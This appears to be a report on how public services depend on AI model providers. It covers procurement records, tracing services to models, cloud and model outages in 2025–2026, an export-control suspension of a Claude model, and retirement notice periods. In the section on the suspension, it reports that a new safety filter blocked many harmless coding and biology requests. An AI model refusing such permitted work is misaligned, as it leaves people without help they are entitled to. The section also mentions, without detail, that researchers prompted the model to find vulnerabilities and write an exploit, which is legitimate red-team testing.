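The United States publishes more about its contracts than most countries, but an official there would run into many of the same problems. USAspending.gov, the federal spending database, lists the agency, recipient, amount, dates and a short description for each contract, with no field for the AI model. Searching the descriptions for "Claude" or "ChatGPT" finds only the purchases whose descriptions include those names. Spending data can also be misleading. GSA's $1 deals are an extreme case, because agencies could give a model to thousands of staff and add almost nothing to the totals.

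Subaward reports cover the companies that a prime contractor hires, but they can miss model providers for two reasons. First, prime contractors report only the subcontracts they sign themselves, so a model provider hired by a subcontractor does not appear. Second, the federal procurement rules have long excluded supply agreements that benefit several contracts or that a contractor normally charges to overheads. A contractor's company-wide account with a model provider fits that exclusion well. A contractor could therefore follow the rules, run a public service on Claude and never report Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is part of why the Pentagon could not simply look up its contractors' use of Claude in 2026.

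The closest American equivalent of the ATRS is the set of AI use case inventories that federal agencies publish. An executive order first required them in 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. An entry describes a system's purpose, such as summarising public comments on a proposed rule, and gives details like its stage of development and whether the agency built or bought it. The inventories include many internal uses that the ATRS leaves out, so they should be more likely to include something like the IT chatbot.

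Each entry describes a use of AI rather than a model, so counting dependence on a provider would require searching every text field for the names of providers, models and platforms. One would then merge different spellings, read each match to remove false ones, and count each remaining use case once. The result would be a minimum, because some entries don't identify the provider. An entry that mentions only "Bedrock" might involve Claude or another company's model, and one that mentions "a commercial large language model" could involve anything. Agencies also differ in how much they write, so an agency with many matches may depend more on the provider or may just disclose more. The count would therefore not be a reliable measure of a provider's market share.

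The inventories also have a large gap because the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual uses. This leaves out GenAI.mil, which has two million weekly users. Annual inventories also can't promptly reflect decisions such as GSA's removal of Claude, which took effect between editions.

### Secrecy and the case for a confidential register

So far, information has mostly been missing because nobody collected it, but sometimes a public body has it and declines to publish it. In answer to a freedom of information request, the Cabinet Office disclosed that ten of eleven AI tools ran on American companies' models, but it withheld its continuity plans. The company that made the request sells help with moving between suppliers, so it benefits if the public worries about being locked in. This is a reason to treat its conclusions with caution, but it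 casts little doubt on the count, which came from the Cabinet Office.

The count doesn't show how much the tools depend on any one company. Ten tools on American models could all use one provider's model, or they could be spread fairly evenly across three companies. One company's outage would stop all ten in the first case and three or four in the second. An order from the US government could stop all ten in either case. Because the plans are withheld, an outsider can't tell whether losing any of the tools would matter.

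There is a serious argument for withholding this information. With a public list of services, models and fallbacks, an attacker would know which provider to attack to do the most damage and which services have no fallback. The list could also help someone manipulate a particular tool, since they could take their time studying the model and version it uses. Under the ATRS policy, risks like these are grounds for leaving details out.

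But this argument only concerns who should read the list. If Claude fails, the Cabinet Office's continuity planners need to know which tools run on it, and a confidential register would serve them as well as a public one. Some financial regulators already require banks to keep registers of their technology suppliers. The register would need protection, because a file listing every department's weak points would be a target for theft. Departments could reduce that risk by holding the details themselves and giving the centre only each service's provider, model, platform and longest tolerable outage.

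Keeping a register confidential prevents outsiders from correcting it, so errors may go unnoticed until the register is needed in an emergency. Because the ATRS is public, Tesseract could assemble its records into one dataset, and anyone can notice a record that names a retired model. Publishing totals from a confidential register, such as the number of critical services per provider, would allow some outside scrutiny without identifying the services. Even a total might reveal too much about a small department, so the government would probably have to publish combined figures for several departments.

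### Tracing one service to its model

For any register, public or confidential, somebody has to find out what each service runs on. For the benefits office and its rented case-management software, this work could go in the following order, starting with the easiest checks.

1. Read the contract, including its schedules and any later changes. It gives the vendor's name, the product, and sometimes the main subcontractors and a duty to report changes. It will miss a model that arrived in an update after signature, and any tool that the vendor regards as part of its own equipment. If the office bought through a reseller, the vendor's terms may be in a separate document that the office has never opened.

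2. Check the vendor's list of subprocessors. An entry for OpenAI or Anthropic is a strong clue. An entry for AWS is a weak one, because AWS could be storing files, running Claude or both. As with DWP's Work Hub, the model provider may not be on the list at all if it never receives personal data. A tool that handles no personal data may have no list.

3. Read the technical documentation: help pages, release notes, architecture diagrams and the ATRS record if there is one. This is the step most likely to give the exact model and version. The danger is that the document describes an earlier system. Someone who found only the pilot documents for GOV.UK Chat would conclude that it depended on OpenAI.

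4. Examine network logs, which record the connections that computers actually made. If the office's own software calls Bedrock, its logs should show connections to Bedrock's address. The address identifies the platform and usually the region, but the model's name travels inside the encrypted request, so the office would have to look for it in the logs of its cloud account. For rented software the office's logs show only a connection to the vendor, whose servers make the call to the model out of sight. Logs can also miss rare uses: a month of records from June will not reveal a model that runs only at the end of the financial year.

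5. Ask the vendor for a signed statement, or attestation, of every model the product uses, what each one does, which platform hosts it and what happens when it is unavailable. For rented software this may be the only way past the vendor's servers. DWP's security checks on suppliers continue for the life of a contract, according to UK Parliament, so it could add these questions without inventing a new process. The vendor may not know what its own suppliers use, however, and the statement starts to age on the day somebody signs it. Wording matters too. A vendor asked which models it "makes available to users" could truthfully leave out one that sorts letters in the background.

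The steps are most useful when their results conflict. If the contract doesn't mention AI but the vendor's release notes describe "smart triage", someone should ask the vendor about it. If the attestation lists one model and the cloud account's logs show two, the second may be a working fallback, a test that an engineer forgot to switch off, or an undisclosed dependency.

Even a perfect trace would tell the official only which services use a provider's models, not which would stop without them. To find that out, the office can ask the vendor to block the model in a test copy of the software and run a day's letters through it. The letters might go into a queue for clerks to sort, in which case the office needs to check whether it has enough clerks. Or the software might refuse to open any case without a label, including cases that a clerk could have handled without a model. The test would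 then have revealed a single point of failure that none of the five steps would have shown.

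## How cloud and data-centre outages reach AI-dependent services

Blocking the model in a test copy of the software shows what happens when only the model is unavailable. In a real outage at the company that hosts the model, a benefits office could also lose its case-management software, staff logins and phone lines, which may include its planned fallback. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that should have backed each other up.

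The best-known recent example is the failure of July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows software and crashed about 8.5 million computers, including machines in hospitals, airports and English GP surgeries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many computers stayed down until a technician could reach them.

Three more outages followed in the autumn of 2025, this time at companies that host or deliver other organisations' online services. AI products went down in all three, although none of the outages began with a language model.

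### Amazon: a blank address in Virginia

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS. The machines behind that address change constantly, so AWS automated the updates. One program writes lists of the available machines, and a second installs them. AWS runs three copies of the second program, each in a different group of data centres, so that the updates continue if one copy fails.

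That night one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was the newest before starting, but another copy installed a newer one before it finished, so the old list overwrote the new one. The faster copy's routine clean-up, which deletes outdated lists, then deleted the list now in use. This left DynamoDB's address blank and stopped all three copies from installing another list, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

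AWS engineers restored the DynamoDB database's address in just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted another twelve. EC2, AWS's virtual server rental service, tracks its physical machines with short leases that it must keep renewing, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases expired. When it returned, EC2 tried to renew leases across the whole region at once, but they expired again before it could finish. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it.

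Customers could start new servers again after engineers limited incoming work and restarted the affected machines. Many of the new servers had no network connection at first because a second backlog was delaying their settings. The system that checks servers' health began alternating between failing and passing them. Under that load, an automatic safety feature took working capacity out of service, and engineers had to switch the feature off to restore it.

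In Britain the outage lasted from 07:48 on a Monday until 22:20. HM Revenue & Customs was among the organisations whose websites had problems, and the AI search company Perplexity blamed AWS for its own outage. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Organisations that run their phone lines on Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre service, had problems twice. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff could not sign in. A benefits office that used Connect could therefore have lost the phone lines through which staff were meant to help callers if its software failed.

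AWS ran the three copies on separate machines, but all of them could write to the same address, so this redundancy gave no protection and made the collision possible. Separate regions worked better, because customers who kept database replicas elsewhere could still use them. Even so, some customers could not sign in to manage servers outside Virginia for about an hour and a half. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then locked out legitimate customers. A council with all its servers in London might have had a working service but no way to change its settings or report a fault.

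### Microsoft and Cloudflare: one bad file everywhere

Nine days later, Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a network that receives visitors' requests on behalf of websites and passes them on, had an outage. Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains that such a network replaces many independent routes across the internet with a single private one. Azure Front Door has more than 210 locations around the world, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), in which three Microsoft managers describe what the company changed after the outage.

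The Stack reported that Microsoft blamed the Azure outage on "an inadvertent tenant configuration change". Safety checks should have stopped the change, but a software defect let the faulty deployment bypass them, according to *Azure outage* (2025), a blogger's summary. The invalid settings then spread through the network, and locations worldwide began rejecting requests or letting them time out. Having 210 locations protects a website from a fire or a cut cable at one of them, but helps little when they all receive the same bad settings.

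The outage ran from 15:45 UTC on 29 October to 00:05 the next day. Engineers blocked further changes and restored the last settings known to work. They then brought traffic back gradually to avoid overloading recovering services, according to *RESOLVED* (2025), a Boston University notice to staff and students.

Mintlify's *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) lists Heathrow Airport and the Scottish Parliament among the organisations affected. The parliament had to postpone votes because its electronic voting system was not working. Particle News reported that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had problems along with Outlook and Teams. A caseworker who drafts letters with Copilot would usually respond to a Copilot failure by writing the letter unaided and sending it from Outlook, but this outage disrupted Outlook too. The portal for managing Azure also ran behind Front Door until engineers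 moved it.

Cloudflare does a similar job for a large share of the world's websites and also blocks attacks on them. Its outage of 18 November 2025 started with a machine-learning model, though not a language model. The model estimates how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the traits to look for. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network to keep up with attackers.

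Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query that produces a file of traits then began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 traits to past the software's limit of 200. Machines that loaded the file crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

For a while the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers had updated only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence. Staff suspected an attack. They restored an old file by 14:30 and had everything running by 17:06, just over five and a half hours after the first errors.

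Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one at the time. Both versions loaded the same file, so neither served as a backup for the other. The new version returned errors. The old version kept working but scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. Many customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots.

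Cloudflare's global outage on 18 November 2025 took down ChatGPT and other services, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* (2025). OpenAI's models were presumably running normally, but people could not reach them. New Jersey's public transport agency warned passengers that its website might be slow or unavailable. A list of the models a service uses would not have revealed the risk of this outage, because Cloudflare supplies no part of the models.

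### 3 September 2026: three model providers at once

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half of each other. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that morning that outages at any one of them are common, but that it was unusual for all three to be down together. Grok is made by SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, which some reports still call xAI.

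Most of the times below come from the companies' own status updates, as copied by the monitoring services IsDown, in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and Pulsetic, in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The start times for the Claude and Grok outages come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the end time for Grok's comes from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. OpenAI gave the times of the routing error in a statement to WIRED.

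| Time (UTC) | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13:23 | Anthropic | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | SpaceXAI | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 13:41 | Anthropic | Status page reports that the company has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | OpenAI | A routing error makes ChatGPT and Codex, a coding tool, unavailable to some users |
| 14:58 | OpenAI | First notice appears on the status page |
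| 15:17 | OpenAI | Fix for the routing error is in place |
| 15:25 | Anthropic | Only two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have problems |
| 15:50 | OpenAI | Status page reports a mitigation |
| 16:16 | Anthropic | Impact ends |
| 16:55 | OpenAI | Status page marks the incident as resolved |
| 17:05 | SpaceXAI | Grok is back |

All three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16, if OpenAI's problems were continuous, which they may not have been. OpenAI told WIRED that its fix was in place at 15:17, but it did not report a mitigation on its status page until 33 minutes later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) treats this as a second period of errors. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was 34 minutes.

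The failures were also partial. Anthropic's published list of affected models, which it called exhaustive, included only its largest models. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku models were not on it, though WIRED noticed brief problems with Sonnet 5 shortly after 16:00. An office that used a small Claude model to sort its letters might not have noticed any failures.

SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to unnamed "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI did not explain what had failed. Anthropic, which was known to be renting computers in Memphis from SpaceXAI, spoke only of an "infrastructure issue" and declined to comment to WIRED.

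### The lease on Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic announced it would take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. The site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic planned to use it mainly to answer requests from Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

SpaceX had already struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, the company ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. These problems may help explain why the site was available to rent, but they are poor evidence about how reliably it can serve Claude.

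According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Musk announced that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic.

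A public body that buys Claude from Anthropic may depend partly on a data-centre provider that it has no contract with and that sells a competing model. Even carefully tracing the service from contract to network logs would probably miss this dependency, because the logs show traffic only as far as Anthropic's address.

### Did Memphis take down Claude?

Good circumstantial evidence suggests that the Claude and Grok outages were connected. The two services failed seven minutes apart, Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI in Memphis, and SpaceXAI apologised to "partners", in the plural. IsDown's automatic summary also reports that Claude users saw the error code for an overloaded server, as one would expect if a provider suddenly had fewer computers for the same number of requests.

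Other details fit less well. Claude's errors appeared seven minutes before Grok's, which is odd if Grok's data centre was the cause, but status pages record when each company noticed a problem, and those times could easily differ by seven minutes. Claude also recovered 49 minutes before Grok. Anthropic could have moved the work to computers it rents from Amazon or Google, but it has not said that it did.

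It is also unclear which building failed. If Anthropic really had all of Colossus 1, Grok was running elsewhere, so the fault that stopped it must have involved SpaceXAI's larger site, Colossus 2, or something the two sites share. By June, Anthropic had also booked capacity at Colossus 2, and Google had bought capacity from SpaceXAI, according to Willison. The "compute partners" could include Google. Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini that day, but CircleID found no incident in Google's public record.

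An AI provider with several suppliers, as Anthropic has, can still fail to answer most requests after losing one data centre if it runs close to its capacity. Suppose a provider can answer 100 requests a second and receives 90. A data centre with 15% of its capacity fails, so it can now answer only 85. In the first second, five requests fail. If customers' software retries each failed request a second later, 95 requests arrive in the next second and ten fail. By the end of the first minute, 300 requests are waiting to be retried and nearly four out of five attempts fail. A real service would deteriorate more slowly, because well-designed software waits longer between attempts and some users give up.

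The Memphis outage most likely caused or contributed to Claude's problems. This is an inference, and it does not apply to OpenAI, which gave a separate cause. Nobody has confirmed a common cause for all three. AWS, Microsoft and Google's cloud reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

Three months later, none of the three companies appears to have published a technical account like those from AWS and Cloudflare. OpenAI's incident page does not mention the routing error. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, customers cannot judge how likely such an overlap is to happen again. Anthropic has published such an account before, in 2025, when it explained three overlapping bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks (InfoQ, 2025).

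### The overload hypothesis

Some users also suggested that when Claude and Grok went down, so many people switched to ChatGPT that it failed too. If so, the three services could have failed together without sharing a supplier. That would make a second provider a less reliable fallback for a public body, since thousands of other organisations would be switching to the same provider in the same hour.

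According to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024), Claude and Perplexity had shorter outages during a long ChatGPT outage on 4 June 2024, and some observers wondered whether ChatGPT users had overloaded the two services by switching to them.

Customers who switch providers during an outage could add substantially to the other provider's load. If a tenth of Anthropic's business moved to OpenAI, OpenAI's load would rise by about 18%, according to a rough calculation from Menlo's spending shares (55% for Anthropic and 31% for OpenAI). Spending is a crude measure of requests, and many customers cannot switch within an hour. The figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT as a website or app, where OpenAI's trouble was most visible.

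OpenAI failed last, 80 minutes after Claude, which fits the explanation that a surge of displaced users overloaded it. But the known details of the failure suggest a different cause. The company attributed it to a routing error, and users saw "404" errors, which mean that a page could not be found, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). An overloaded service more often reports that it is busy or unavailable. People whose chatbot stops working also usually try another within minutes, so a surge should have arrived well before 14:43. Both explanations could be true if engineers made a mistake while rerouting traffic to cope with a surge, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

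OpenAI could settle the question with its own records, most usefully by comparing requests per minute between 13:23 and 14:43 with the same period on previous Thursdays. A jump soon after Claude failed would support the hypothesis, and ordinary traffic would rule it out. A log of changes to OpenAI's network would show whether someone altered a route just before the error, and why. Companies that automatically switch requests between model providers could report how much traffic they moved, and where.

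Outsiders can run a weaker test with the public status histories. They could count how often ChatGPT had an incident in the two hours after each major Claude outage over the past two years, then compare that with the same hours on days when Claude was working. A clear excess would suggest that failures spread from one provider to another, but it would not show whether the cause was users switching services or a shared supplier. The comparison must use the same hours because outages may cluster at busy times of day even if nobody switches.

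An office with Claude as its main model and ChatGPT as its backup would have found both failing that afternoon, whatever the cause. The cause does affect what the office should do next. If Memphis caused Claude's problems and OpenAI's error was a coincidence, ChatGPT is still a reasonable backup. If users switching from Claude caused OpenAI's error, ChatGPT is least reliable when the office needs it, and the office should reserve capacity in advance or keep a fallback that does not depend on a popular model.

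### A thin record of harm to public services

The cloud outages of 2025 affected public bodies such as HM Revenue & Customs and the Scottish Parliament. But no public body appears to have reported that a model outage, on 3 September or any other day, interrupted a service to citizens.

The nearest case is Duke University, a private institution in North Carolina. Duke IT's *AI* (2026) records that the outages affected ChatGPT Edu and DukeGPT, two AI services the university offers. Duke posted its first notice about OpenAI at 15:11 UTC, 28 minutes after the routing error began. It first mentioned Claude at 15:29, two hours after Anthropic's first notice, when most Claude models had already recovered. Duke IT's *AI Gateway* (2026) records another incident with Anthropic's models two days later, this time in the gateway that connects the university's software to them. The notices do not describe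 any effect on teaching or administration, but they are more than most governments publish about their AI tools.

The British services whose suppliers are publicly known were probably unaffected on 3 September. GOV.UK Chat and DWP's Work Hub use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's list of affected products included its website, its coding and office tools and its own API, but not Bedrock, and AWS reported no downtime. A service that called Anthropic directly could therefore have failed while one that reached the same model through Amazon kept working. ChatGPT and Grok had become available on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil three days earlier. There seems to be no public account of whether its users had problems, and the government versions of these models may run on separate computers.

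The lack of reports is only weak evidence that few public services would stop if they lost a model for three hours on a Thursday. A public body has little reason to announce such a failure, and its staff may not know that a model was involved. If the benefits office stopped processing letters from 14:23 to 17:16 British time, staff might log the incident as "case-management system slow". They would have a backlog of about 1,500 letters and would not connect it with the failure in Memphis.

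### What carries over from clouds to models

InfoQ (2025) reported that the 2025 outages led AWS customers to debate whether to spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. Some of the lessons apply almost unchanged to AI models.

Running a service on many machines protects it only from faults that affect some of them. AWS had three copies of a program and Microsoft had 210 locations, but one blank address at AWS and one bad file at Microsoft disrupted everything that depended on them. Model providers also have shared parts, such as the systems that check keys, filter requests and choose which computers answer. Anthropic described an example in its account of three bugs in 2025. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, which helps protect it against the loss of one supplier, but a routing fault still affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst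 hour. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different chips, so users' complaints formed a confusing pattern that pointed to no single cause.

A fallback that is already running is also safer than one that somebody has to start. During the AWS outage, virtual servers that were running before the fault stayed healthy, while customers who tried to start new ones got errors for most of the day. An office that planned to start its backup system only when the main one failed would have run into the same errors. For a model, a running backup is a second model that handles a few real letters every day, so that the office knows the account, the prompt and the capacity work.

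An office that wants to leave a cloud provider can save a server image, a file that holds a complete copy of a server's operating system and software, and start it on another company's cloud. This is often difficult, since an application built around Amazon's DynamoDB database service needs rewriting before it will run anywhere else, but the office can do that work in advance without asking Amazon. It cannot do the same with a closed model such as Claude or GPT, because the provider keeps the weights. Anthropic can offer Claude on several clouds, which protects customers when one of those clouds fails, but Anthropic decides which clouds and for how long.

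A model is in one respect easier to replace than a cloud provider. Moving a database means copying millions of records and keeping both copies in sync, but a model that sorts letters doesn't need to store anything between letters. An office could send one letter to Claude and the next to GPT. However, GPT won't behave exactly as Claude did. A server image works the same way on a new host, whereas a different model might put some appeals in the wrong queue.

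## How access ends by legal order, contract or model retirement

A government order, a decision by the provider or the model's planned retirement can also cut off an office's access to its model, even when every computer in the chain is working.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its newest model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with strong filters against misuse. It also released a version with fewer filters, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

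At 5:21pm in Washington that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive cited national security without giving details. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

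Americans also lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic, which had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, disabled both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). An API key does not show the citizenship of the person behind a request. An American agency may employ foreign contractors, and an American software company may have customers in fifty countries. Greenberg Traurig points out that such a rule can also cover internal tools and automated processes that pass requests to the model, if foreign nationals can use them.

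*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59pm (2:59am on Saturday in London), just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The script then received the same error code that requests to retired models receive, with a message recommending Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch without opening a new account.

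On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products and API the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited a little longer.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique that prompted the directive. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocked a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding. When a request is blocked, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These complaints are anecdotal, but Anthropic's own account confirms that the product behaved differently when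 it returned under the same name.

No public body appears to have reported that the suspension interrupted a service to citizens. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that unnamed "select government organizations" regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, so some American agencies had probably lost it for two weeks. Few public services could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days. The most likely exceptions were services using products that automatically switch to a provider's latest model.

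On 15 June, three days after the directive, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own API as planned. The model was about a year old, and GOV.UK Chat had been using it through Bedrock, which has a separate retirement timetable. The planned retirement probably affected more working services than the emergency order did. An order covering every Claude model would have been far more serious for Britain, because it would have applied to GOV.UK Chat and Work Hub, whose users are nearly all foreign nationals under American law.

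The chance of another recall depends on the standard the government applies. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the same demonstration. It also believes that no provider can yet make a model resist every such bypass. If so, a government that recalled models on this basis could recall any of them. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that Anthropic's defence is awkward given its own warnings about how dangerous the model was. It adds that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so the order may not have been neutral oversight.

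Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, and is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Recalls should become less likely, because officials could raise objections before release and the scale would give them a reason to ignore minor findings. A hold before release, like the one on GPT-5.6, delays an improvement but can't break a service already running.

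### What contracts allow

A customer who lost Fable 5 may have had no remedy. Most contracts with AI providers give the provider broad rights to suspend service to comply with regulation, according to Mishcon de Reya. Cloud platforms have similar powers. AWS's terms allow it to "change, discontinue, or deprecate" any model on Bedrock at any time with notice, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Microsoft can retire a model on shortened notice if the model has security or compliance problems.

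Providers can also suspend an account for breaking their usage policy, and one account may serve many public bodies. Suppose a vendor sells letter-sorting software to 40 councils and sends all their requests through its own account. If someone at one council uses the software to write scam emails, the provider could suspend the account and cut off the other 39 councils too. Those councils would have no contract with the provider under which to appeal.

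New contract terms can make a model unusable for a customer who has done nothing wrong. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A benefits office that had promised claimants that no supplier would store their letters could not use the model to sort those letters.

Price rises seldom stop a small service. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 at an introductory rate and doubled the price on 1 December, as it had announced, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog. A doubling would add only about £1,500 a year to the benefits office's bill, but a contact centre that handles 100,000 conversations a day might have to cut back until the next budget. Staying on an old model can also cost more, because AWS charges a higher rate for some older models in the last months before retirement.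 Barking Iguana, a software blog, gives the higher rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

Limits on access are a bigger danger, especially for a backup. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to preserve capacity. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September, customers may lose access to a model after 15 days of inactivity once its retirement notice begins. Daily use would prevent this, but an office that kept such a model for emergencies and never called it could discover that it had lost access on the day its main model failed.

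### Sixty days to replace a model

Retirement is the most predictable way to lose a model, but how much warning an office gets varies widely with how it accesses the model. The table compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS, Microsoft and DigitalOcean (a smaller cloud company) with the notice Google gave for three models in autumn 2026.

| Route to the model | Notice before retirement | What happens on the date |
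|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised ones, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Google's Gemini API | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 for Gemini 4 Argon, none for Gemini 3.7 Flash | A newer model answers |
| Amazon Bedrock (models launched since 7 September 2026) | Usually 6 months, for some models 45 days | Requests fail |
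| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | A newer model answers, unless the customer has reserved capacity or switched upgrades off |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, adjustable to match the model provider's schedule | Requests fail |

Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. In 2024, it promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year. It now promises 60 days' notice, and every 2026 retirement announcement that included a date gave 60 to 62 days. It still publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, so customers can start planning before the formal notice.

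A provider may also give less notice than its published policy sets out. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, giving three months' notice rather than six. OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety and compliance, but OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement. A developer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". An office that used GPT-4.1 through Azure had an earlier deadline, because Microsoft listed the model's retirement for 14 October, the day OpenAI gave notice.

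How much notice a public body needs depends on its own procedures. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their internal policies, data-handling restrictions, validation procedures and sector rules before they move work to another model. For a benefits office, that could mean the following:

- The vendor takes two weeks to pass on the provider's notice.
- Staff spend three weeks testing the replacement on old letters and adjusting the prompt.
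- Security and data-protection reviews take another three weeks.
- The change waits four weeks for the next software release.

The process takes 84 days. With 60 days' notice, the letter sorter would be out of action for 24 days, or about 17 working days, and an office with two clerks would build up a backlog of more than 54,000 letters. Doing the tests and reviews at the same time would shorten the process to 63 days. With six months' notice, the office could complete the steps one after another and have about three months to spare.

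American federal agencies can have less time than this. They must formally authorise a system before using it, and a new model may require another security review. Microsoft says that agencies using Azure Government, its separate cloud for American public bodies, can normally start testing a replacement only about 30 days before the old model retires. The company extends the old model's life if the overlap would be shorter. Agencies can start testing about 90 days ahead in Microsoft's commercial cloud, but those that are not allowed to put real case files there would have to use made-up ones.

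### Different answers under the same name

Errors caused by a model's retirement are at least easy to notice. Google and Microsoft often avoid them by redirecting requests to another model, which keeps the service running but may change its answers.

A provider can replace the model an office uses through an alias, a name that always points to the provider's current choice of model. The alias "gemini-flash-latest" switched to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google Cloud also offers aliases that move automatically to the newest stable version. An office that uses an alias has agreed to these changes, but the person who set it up may have left years ago.

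A provider can replace a model even when customers request it by its exact name. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, it announced in its changelog that Gemini 3.8 Flash was now answering requests for the older model. Since 1 December, Gemini 3.8 Flash has also answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those requests are billed at the newer model's price, and differences between the two models can break them.

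Microsoft's automatic upgrades can move offices that started with the same model to different ones. When Microsoft retired a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard customers to GPT-5.1 in its commercial cloud and to GPT-4.1 in Azure Government. Commercial customers can switch off automatic upgrades, but then their service stops on the retirement date. The benefits office with ten clerks should probably switch them off, because the clerks can sort the letters while somebody tests the new model. But a service that ranks emergency calls might do better with an untested model than with none.

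A new filter can change the answers a service receives even if the model itself hasn't changed, as happened with Fable 5. If the benefits office had used Fable 5, any letter that triggered the new filter would have gone to Opus 4.8 instead. A person using a chatbot would see the notification of the switch, but software that reads only the label might ignore it.

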